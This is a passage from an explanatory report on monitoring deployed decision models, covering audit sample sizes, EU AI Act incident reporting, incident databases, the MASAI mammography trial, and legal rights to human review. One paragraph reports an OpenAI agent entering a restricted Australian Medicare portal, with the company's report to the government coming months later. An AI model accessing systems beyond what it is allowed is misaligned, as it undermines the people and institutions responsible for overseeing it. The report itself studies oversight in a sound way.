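That comparison fails when the data stay the same but the correct judgement about them changes. If parliament raises the amount that people can earn without losing benefits, many claims that used to involve an overpayment become correct. The same kinds of claim arrive and the model flags the same kinds of people, so the input and output counts look normal. The office would notice only by checking flagged claims against the new rule.

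Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that patients and clinicians also adapt their questions and expectations as they get used to a general-purpose model. After six months, a chatbot's users may therefore ask questions that the test set didn't include.

Most of these changes would show up in outcomes, but outcome data often arrives late. Suppose a claimant has three months to appeal and the tribunal takes four months to decide. A successful appeal in December may concern a flag from May. If the vendor updated the model in September, the December figures apply to a version the office no longer uses.

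An auditor who investigates a flag within a week gives a much quicker but less certain answer. She may judge a flag correct from the file when a tribunal that saw more payslips would have judged it wrong. The office should later compare a batch of audits with the appeals from the same period to see how often the two disagree.

### The claims that nobody investigates

The office normally learns whether a claim was correct only if someone investigates it, and the model selects which claims are investigated. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem (a label is the confirmed answer for a case).

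Suppose 1,000 overpayments still occur each year, but after an update the model flags 1,430 claims instead of 2,500, and the office finds 400 overpayments instead of 700. The model now misses 600 overpayments instead of 300, while the share of wrong flags is still 72%. A manager might conclude from the fall in overpayments found that claimants have become more careful, and even a thorough audit of the flagged files could not show that the model is missing more of them.

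To find missed cases, the office has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. It can't rely on claims that look odd to a caseworker, because those don't represent the rest. Random checks would also break the loop described earlier, in which a district appears to have more overpayments because the office checks it more.

Checking a sample of unflagged claims takes a lot of work for each overpayment found. With the original model, a sample of 500 would contain about three overpayments. After the update it would contain about six, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The office can get more from the same effort by sampling more heavily from claims that scored just below the threshold and correcting for the uneven sampling in its calculation. It still needs to include some low-scoring claims, because a serious fault might give low scores to claims that should have been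 flagged.

The checks also affect people nobody suspects of wrongdoing. An auditor should start with the records the office already has, and the payment should continue during the audit.

### How many flags to audit

Suppose another update raises the share of wrong flags from 72% to 80%, while the model still flags about 208 claims a month. How many flags does the office have to audit to tell the increase from chance?

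The answer depends on two tolerances. The office might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance (called the power of the test) of noticing if the share really has risen to 80%. It cares only about a rise, so it uses a one-sided test. Let p₀ be the old share of wrong flags and p₁ the new one. The number of audits is approximately

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

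The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.72 and p₁ = 0.80, the fraction is (1.645 × 0.449 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.08, or about 13.44. Its square rounds up to 181.

In a batch of 181 flags, the office would expect about 130 to be wrong at the old rate and 145 at the new rate. It should raise the alarm if 141 or more are wrong.

At 40 audits a month, the office needs about four and a half months to complete the batch. In that time, the model flags about 940 claims and wrongly flags about 75 more people than it would have at the old error rate. The table gives the corresponding figures for faster audits, at 45 minutes a file.

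| Audits a month | Staff hours a month | Months to reach 181 | Claims flagged meanwhile | Extra wrong flags |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 30 | 4.5 | 940 | 75 |
| 80 | 60 | 2.3 | 470 | 38 |
| 120 | 90 | 1.5 | 310 | 25 |
| 208 (every flag) | 156 | 0.9 | 180 | 14 |

The 181 audits take about 136 hours at any pace, but the office doesn't know when a fault will appear, so it would have to keep up the faster pace all year. A less time-consuming plan is to audit 40 flags in an ordinary month and every flag in the month after an update. This works only if the vendor announces its updates, and it doesn't help with drift that has other causes.

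Even four and a half months is optimistic. If the update arrives halfway through a batch, the flags from before it dilute those from after it. There is also a one-in-five chance that a full batch won't reveal the change, in which case the office has to wait for the next one. Checking the running total every Friday and raising the alarm the first time it looks bad would be quicker, but it would push the false alarm rate far above 5% unless the office used a method designed for repeated checks.

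The number of audits needed to detect a fault depends mostly on how much the fault raises the share of wrong flags. Detecting a rise to 90% would take only 31 audits, less than a month's work. Detecting a rise to 74% would take about 3,070, more than all the flags in a year, so the office's audits would probably never catch a fault that small.

The same formula can be used to estimate how much work it takes to monitor the unflagged claims. To notice that the model now misses 600 overpayments instead of 300, the office would have to investigate about 1,370 unflagged claims, which would take more than 1,000 hours. A small office may reasonably decide to check a few hundred and accept that it will notice only a much larger change.

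Collecting enough cases is even harder for small groups. If 2% of flagged claimants have a legal guardian, the model flags about 50 of them a year, and the office would need more than three and a half years to collect 181 even if it audited every one. It would do better to read those 50 files closely and telephone some of the guardians, because one badly handled case can reveal a fault in the process that a percentage would not show.

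### Who acts on the alarm

Suppose the auditor finds her 141st wrong flag. She can't switch the model off, so she writes to a committee that meets in a month, and the vendor then needs six weeks to restore the old version. The model flags another 520 claims in those two and a half months. The loss from this delay is slightly larger than what the office would have gained by doubling its audits from 40 to 80.

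The office should therefore decide in advance who does what. The head of the claims team could have the power to act the same afternoon and hold all letters based on the model's flags. A contract manager could have the right to demand the previous version of the model. Somebody also has to review the claims flagged since the update, because restoring the old model doesn't refund people who have already started making repayments.

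The delay can grow further when the party that discovers a fault isn't the one exposed to it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered a restricted Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI spotted the activity in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the activity and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts".

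### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act specifies who must monitor a high-risk system and whom they must tell, but these duties don't apply to uses such as benefits and hiring until December 2027.

Under Article 26, which covers deployers, the benefits office will have to follow the instructions of the provider (roughly, the developer), monitor how the system operates, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the office has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

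Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guide to such plans. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes the guide's main elements, which include indicators with automatic alerts, periodic accuracy tests and basic training for the people who supervise the system.

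An organisation can become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that this happens when it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or puts its own brand on somebody else's high-risk system. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot as an agent to sift CVs may then have the provider's monitoring duties as well as the deployer's, with no vendor to pass them to.

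Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the national authority. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a guide to the rule in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Harm that the system causes indirectly also counts, for instance when a person acts on its wrong recommendation.

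The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must do so no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that hasn't finished investigating can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

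In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It took comments until 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. It isn't clear that the Commission has issued one, and it is less urgent now that the duties themselves have been postponed.

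*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft for assuming that each incident involves one system and one event. One example is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed prices up without an agreement between the sellers. No single seller's software had failed, so it is hard to say which provider should have filed a report.

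A similar difficulty arises with a single system whose errors are small. None of the benefits office's 75 extra wrong flags is obviously a serious incident, but together they might break equality law if most of them fell on people of one nationality. Somebody would have to compare the groups to find that out. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to analyse data but doesn't specify a method, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They also note that nobody has a duty to combine or publish the serious-incident reports, so a hospital in Portugal may not hear about a fault that a hospital in Finland has reported.

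### Do organisations check their own systems?

American hospitals provide some of the best figures on monitoring because a national survey covers it. Local checks matter in hospitals because the accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied a lot between health systems.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a *Health Affairs* study in which 65% of more than 2,400 hospitals said they used AI or predictive models in 2023. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to have done this testing if they had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. An independent hospital with low margins is therefore more likely to depend on the vendor's figures, even though its patients may differ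 most from those in the vendor's data.

The US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), reported that the share of hospitals using models rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, among about 2,100 that answered. Most of the hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and checked them again after introducing them, but fewer did this for all or most of their models. A hospital that tested only one of its twelve models could therefore be counted as evaluating them.

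Three-quarters of hospitals also told ASTP that several entities were accountable for evaluation. This may mean that both clinicians and statisticians check a model, or that each group assumes the other has done so. All these figures are self-reported, and they don't show how thorough the tests were or whether anyone changed a model afterwards.

#### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for evidence of monitoring in AI incidents. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and excluded scams, copyright disputes, deliberate misuse and other less relevant cases, which left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used automated analysis to search the reports and database fields for signs that the organisation involved had taken the steps set out in the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary American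 framework.

Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases brought the rest to light. The study found evidence of a data protection impact assessment in 0.4% of incidents. In 57.5%, somebody recalled, suspended or removed a system, but usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

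They rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with the monitoring duty in Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the other incidents. They conclude that organisations should adopt internal monitoring before other measures.

Much of this contrast follows from how the researchers measured it. To decide whether an incident complied with Article 72, they used keywords about monitoring and how the incident was detected. An incident that the organisation found itself therefore already met part of the definition of compliance, and a low p-value doesn't correct for that. The researchers do warn that 24 cases is a small sample and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways too.

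The 0.4% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Organisations normally keep data protection assessments private, and a reporter writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention one. The researchers counted only 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied, and the assessment isn't on their list of the nine legal provisions they coded, so it is unclear how they looked for it. Article 72 didn't yet apply in these years, so nobody could have broken it.

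The database also leaves out incidents that were never made public. If an office spots a faulty update in its first week and quietly restores the old version, the fault is unlikely to make the news. The 5% therefore doesn't measure the share of all faults that monitoring catches, which could be much higher. The study does support the narrower claim that when an AI failure becomes public, an outsider has usually noticed it first.

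### Counting incidents

Two public collections supply most of the available counts. Contributors send the AI Incident Database news articles, and sometimes legal filings or academic papers, about harms or near harms in which an AI system played a part. Human editors then group these reports into numbered incidents. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1828, which may not equal the total number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues had counted 1,460 incidents earlier that year.

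The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to collect news stories and a language model to classify them. It listed about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026, up from about 17,991 about six weeks earlier. The total is high partly because it includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Recent entries include a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

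Reports to the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October, Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME*. But part of the growth reflects editors' work. Some of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from older reporting, including a concentrated collection from Kosovo, according to Atherton (2026), who writes the database's regular summaries. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

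Before a harm can enter either collection, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell someone else. The people running the database then have to find the report and judge that it fits. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as six filters. If half of the harms reaching each filter passed it, fewer than 2% would get through all six. Some harms are also much more likely to pass than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot has a good chance of being included, while a credit model that slightly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people write in English has almost no chance.

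A raw count also depends on how often people report harm, how many people use AI, and how often each use goes wrong. If a city has twice as many driverless taxis as last year and 50% more crashes, crashes per taxi have fallen by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and use separately before comparing years.

#### Chatbots and self-harm

They tried this on conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a chatbot reply as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A harmful reply doesn't mean that the user was later injured.

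The databases were of little use for measuring the trend. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of the number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two broad entries, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD's collection, matches rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

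So they built estimates from other sources. They used published figures on ChatGPT's weekly users, its market share and the proportion of its users in the United States to calculate that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of users have such a conversation in any week, the share OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in October 2025. Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate that replies were bad 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

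| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Bad replies increased, but conversations increased faster, so each conversation became less likely to contain a bad reply. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", and they have medium confidence in it. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the estimates of use, they gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating", in which use and harm per use both rise, 9.8%.

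The estimated levels are much less reliable than the direction of change. OpenAI measured bad replies in conversations it had chosen for their difficulty, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. That error cancels out of the comparison if it is the same in both years, but not if other companies' chatbots failed to improve when OpenAI's did. The calculation assumes that apps that play characters improved at the same time and by the same amount as ChatGPT. Those apps are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known cases.

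The yearly figures also don't show when the improvement happened. Under the researchers' assumptions, nothing improved for 19 months, and the whole gain came after OpenAI introduced a new model in August 2025. A monthly comparison would have shown this, and could also have revealed a bad update that lasted only a few weeks.

A regulator needs the share of conversations that go wrong to judge whether a safeguard works, while a crisis line needs the total number of them to decide how many people to hire. On these estimates, that total rose by 1.6 million.

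## What makes human review effective, and when can a person demand it?

The benefits office can learn from monitoring that its caseworkers let too many wrong flags through, but someone still has to stop those flags from reaching claimants. The office can change how caseworkers review flags, and the law can give claimants a right to have a person look at their case.

### Remedies for reviewers who miss errors

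| Remedy | Best support for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the machine's answer | Laboratory experiments | Slower reviews, which people dislike |
| Explanations and displays of uncertainty | Laboratory experiments with mixed results | More trust in some wrong answers |
| Extra reviewers for selected cases | A large randomised trial | Less checking of the other cases |
| Planted test cases | Long use in airport screening, argument elsewhere | Staff time |
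| Limits on workload | Argument and small workshops | More staff, or fewer cases |
| Power to override without penalty | Argument and past failures | Some overrides are wrong or biased |
| Suspension rules fixed in advance | Practice in clinical trials, argument elsewhere | False alarms that interrupt a working system |

A caseworker who forms her own view of a claim before she sees why the model flagged it can compare the two. Green cites research in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision first. In one of those experiments, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs that forced people to think before accepting advice reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an office that asks its staff to choose the software may end up with less effective review.

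Another problem for the benefits office is that a caseworker who opens a file already knows the model flagged it. The office could add 500 randomly chosen unflagged claims to the year's 2,500 flagged ones and hide which are which until she has recorded her view. At 45 minutes a file, the extra claims would take 375 hours. Reviewing them would also give the office some evidence about the overpayments the model misses.

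Explanations are easier to provide but can increase trust in wrong answers. They probably help most when they point to something a person can check. A caseworker can follow up "two employers in March" by telephoning the employers, but can't do that with a list of the model's most heavily weighted inputs. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that showing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate, perhaps because people can know that an answer is doubtful without having a better one.

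Workload limits address a simpler problem, lack of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The four workshops studied people's experience of the work and did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors. The office can cap the number of files a caseworker reviews in a day, but a caseworker could easily evade a minimum time per file by leaving the file open on the screen.

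Giving reviewers more time won't help if disagreeing with the software is risky for them. Where an agency requires a written reason only for overrides, the easiest change is to require an equally good reason for approvals. Managers also have to stop treating a high override rate as poor performance. Overrides can be biased, so Green wants agencies to record them and check for racial disparities. Australia's home-care assessors had no power to override the software, and no amount of time or training could have made up for that.

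### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that human review can work alongside AI comes from breast cancer screening in south-west Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but Lund University notes that radiologists are in short supply. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers used AI software to decide which mammograms needed two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

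Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 7% of the examinations received the top score.

The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to turn on the marks only at the end of the reading. The trial therefore used a partial version of having radiologists decide before they see the AI's output. The researchers showed radiologists the score so that they would know how likely cancer was in each risk group, and so raise fewer false alarms among low-risk images and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones.

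The researchers told the radiologists to call a woman back for further tests if her examination was in the highest-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists called back only 38.9% of that group, so they were clearly using their power to override the software, and often, even on its strongest warnings.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
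|---|---:|---:|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 29% more cancers detected, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The number of false alarms was almost the same.

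AI-supported screening could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so a higher detection rate is not enough to show that it is safe. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as the main outcome, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard double reading group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

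The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The upper limit of 18% narrowly met that condition. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

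MASAI tested the procedure as a whole, so it can't show how much the hidden marks, the visible scores or the extra readings each contributed. Other procedures have produced different results. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, replacing one of two radiologists with AI in another Swedish study gave a detection rate 4% higher than the standard one. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each image, adding AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The meta-analysis pooled these studies with MASAI but advised against using the pooled figure, because the studies had addressed different questions.

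#### What the benefits office lacks

At least one radiologist looked at every image in MASAI, including those with the lowest scores, whereas nobody at the benefits office looks at most of the 47,500 unflagged claims. If the office copied only the trial's labour-saving part, it would have less protection than the Swedish women did.

The radiologists were also experienced. Eleven of the sixteen read more than 5,000 examinations a year. They could learn from what happened to the women they called back, whereas a caseworker who approves a wrong flag may never find out that it was wrong. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' feedback may help explain why detection increased more in the full trial than among the first 80,000 women.

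Doctors could tell from tissue samples whether a patient had cancer, and a cancer registry recorded cases that screening had missed. The office has no such registry of overpayments. Its appeals cover only people who complain, and its own investigations can be wrong. It would have to pay for random checks to get comparable evidence.

The consequences of a false alarm also differ. A woman called back by doctors has an anxious wait and further tests, which usually settle the question. A claimant may have to find old payslips when her payments are about to stop. The Swedish programme could also fall back on double reading when the software failed to produce a score, as it did for 342 women, but an office that has let its manual reviewers go has no such fallback.

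The office can still copy the trial's method by randomly assigning flags to the old review or a new one, having an independent team establish the correct answer in both groups, and counting the wrong flags that get through. It could also borrow the trial's idea of a second reader, but only for flags that would stop a payment. Each caseworker would record a decision before seeing the other's.

### How to test reviewers with planted cases

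The quickest way to find out how many wrong flags caseworkers catch is to give them some that the office already knows are wrong. Airport security tests operators the same way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The operator learns afterwards whether she spotted one. Participants at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report also proposed measuring whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs.

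Suppose the office takes 100 old files in which the model wrongly flagged a claim, changes the names and dates, and mixes them into the queue over two months. Caseworkers know about the test but not which files belong to it. Someone has to play the employer on the telephone, or the test would measure only what caseworkers can find on paper. The office must also stop the letters from going out.

The caseworkers reject 45 of the 100 planted flags, so their estimated catch rate is 45%. The usual approximation gives the uncertainty:

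1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.098

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 35% to 55%. About 990 of the year's 1,800 wrong flags (55%) would pass, though the number could plausibly be between 810 and 1,170.

This estimate depends on the planted flags being about as hard to recognise as real ones. Old files uncovered by an appeal may be easier, since somebody managed to prove the mistake. The office also needs to plant some correct flags, because a caseworker who rejected everything would score 100% on the wrong ones. It should not use the results to rank its staff, because individual scores can vary widely by chance. If each person sees ten wrong flags, someone who catches 45% on average will score two or fewer, or seven or more, about one time in five.

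#### From the catch rate to a decision

The office needs to set its limit before it sees the result. Suppose it will not accept wrongly pursuing more than 500 people a year. With 1,800 wrong flags, caseworkers would have to catch at least 72% of them. Even the top of the interval, 55%, is far below that, so the office should hold all letters based on the model's flags without waiting for a larger test. If caseworkers had rejected 68 of the 100, the interval would run from 59% to 77%, and the office would need more planted cases to tell whether caseworkers were meeting the 72% threshold.

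While the letters are on hold, the office can look for the cause. Suppose caseworkers have been spending 15 minutes on each file. The office gives them 45 minutes and permission to telephone employers, then plants another 100 wrong flags. They reject 82. The interval for the rejection rate is about 74% to 90%, all of it above the limit, so the office can resume sending letters. If they had rejected only 50, lack of time would not have been the main problem, and the model should stay off.

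The extra time costs money, so the office has to compare its options. The table assumes that caseworkers approve every correct flag and that 28% of flags are correct under each option.

| Option | Review hours a year | Wrong flags that pass | Overpayments found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,500 flags at 15 minutes | 625 | 990 | 700 |
| 2,500 flags at 45 minutes | 1,875 | 324 | 700 |
| 833 flags at 45 minutes | 625 | 108 | 233 |
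| No model, 833 random claims at 45 minutes | 625 | Not applicable | 17 |

Proper review of all the flags takes another 1,250 hours and spares 666 people, which is a little under two hours for each person spared. An office that doesn't have the hours for this can review a third of the flags properly. It will find fewer overpayments, though probably more than 233 if it keeps the flags with the highest scores. It shouldn't choose the option in the first row, which looks least burdensome only because the burden falls on the 990 people who pass through the check.

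This kind of rule has not been trialled in benefits offices. Medical researchers do something similar. The MASAI team, for example, set its 20% margin in advance and scheduled a safety analysis after about 80,000 women. The main argument for such a rule is that managers find it hard to call a result unacceptable once stopping would be expensive. A strict rule will sometimes suspend a good system by chance, so the office should be able to restart it quickly after a second test.

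### What the law counts as human review

An affected person can't see the office's test results and may not know that a model was involved. Laws can help, but their requirements differ.

| Law | When a person must be involved | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | Understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
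| GDPR, Article 22 | When software alone makes a decision with serious effects, in the cases where the law allows this | Intervene, hear the affected person and reconsider |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | After such a decision, if the affected person asks | Intervene, and consider the person's objections |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Before a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary | Review the case individually and use independent medical judgement |

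#### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly tells developers how to build a system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to interpret its output, notice when it behaves strangely, decide not to use it in a particular case, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

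These duties have been postponed to December 2027 for benefits and hiring. They set no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an office might comply on paper even if its caseworkers approve 990 wrong flags a year. Langer and colleagues also note uncertainty about an exemption for systems that perform only a "preparatory task". A system that profiles individuals cannot use this exemption, even if a vendor argues that flagging claims only prepares a decision.

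Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not give a claimant the right to demand a review. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The explanation can help them complain, but they have to rely on other law to get the decision changed.

#### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

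Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as is usually the case for a benefits office, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

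In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling made it harder to argue that "solely" excludes any decision a person signs, as the word seems to suggest and organisations have often assumed. In the case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared information and that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation, and the lender would not have known how the score worked.

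The ruling concerned a company that sends a score to another company, so it is less clear how it applies to a caseworker and a model in the same office. But by the same reasoning, a claimant could argue that the model has in effect decided if caseworkers approve nearly every flag. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In the invented office, caseworkers who catch 45% of wrong flags approve about 1,690 of the 2,500 flags, or 68%, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that is strong reliance.

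European data protection regulators offer a more practical test in their guidance on Article 22. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to make it clearer that a company can rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

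#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't otherwise define the phrase, but it lets ministers make regulations about what qualifies.

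The Act also allows more automation than before. An organisation can generally let software make significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records in many benefit claims.

For a claimant without such data, the change means that a human is involved after the decision instead of before it, and only if she asks. The safeguard then depends on how well the organisation's letters and telephone line work. If a claimant doesn't understand the letter or is too ill to reply, the automated decision stands.

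#### Arizona

Arizona took the opposite approach for health insurance. Under HB 2175, in force since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a claim or a request for advance approval before the insurer refuses it on grounds of medical necessity, even if the patient doesn't ask for a review. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on a recommendation from another source, including software.

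A signature alone would not show that this had happened. *ProPublica* reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a system that matched treatments to diagnoses. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, according to the report. Cigna disputed this account of its process. The Arizona law sets no minimum time, so its effect depends on whether regulators look at the records. It also generally can't cover health plans that large employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

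Across these laws, human involvement is most clearly meaningful when the reviewer sees evidence beyond the machine's answer, has time to consider it, and can change the result without asking permission. An organisation could show this from its own records, but results from planted cases would be stronger evidence because they show whether reviewers use their power to change results.

### How much can appeals correct?

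Someone who doesn't get a proper review can still appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, publishes figures on appeals in two large US insurance programmes. The figures cover insurance decisions in general because insurers don't report which refusals involved software.

| | Refusals | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plans on HealthCare.gov, claims, 2023 | 73 million | Less than 1% | 44% |
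| Medicare Advantage, advance approvals, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 81% |

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for older and disabled people, and advance approval means that the insurer must agree before the patient receives care. Only about 470,000 of the 4.1 million refusals were appealed. Insurers reversed about 380,000 of those, which is 81% of the appealed refusals but 9% of all refusals. The appeals data alone can't show how many refusals were wrong. If every reversal exposed a mistake, the error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if every refusal without an appeal was correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

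People who appeal differ from those who don't. Patients with strong cases have more reason to try, and so do those whose doctor's office will write the letter. That would make the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate among denials that nobody appealed. But people who are very ill, work long hours or read English poorly may give up on equally strong cases. Some patients pay for the treatment themselves or die before they can appeal. A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, because the appeal may include a test result the insurer had not seen.

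A lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows how easily people confuse the share of appealed refusals that are reversed with the share of all refusals that are wrong. Patients' families allege that nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, has a 90% error rate. They base this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the reversals prove errors in about 0.18% of refusals and reveal little about the rest. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions. The Australian home-care reviews have the same limitation.

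Even when most appeals succeed, they correct few errors if few people appeal. Suppose that, of the 990 people the benefits office wrongly pursues, 10% appeal and 80% of those win. The office corrects 79 cases and leaves 911 uncorrected. At the same success rate, about 62% would have to appeal for the office to correct half the cases.

The office can make appealing easier by putting a telephone number and the disputed fact at the top of the letter, and by keeping payments unchanged until the appeal ends. If a claimant wins because the model counted one employer as two, staff should also search for everyone with the same pattern and correct their records without waiting for them to complain. Tribunal victories against Robodebt helped so few people because nobody did this. The office could also investigate a random sample of people who did not appeal, to estimate how many had a good case.

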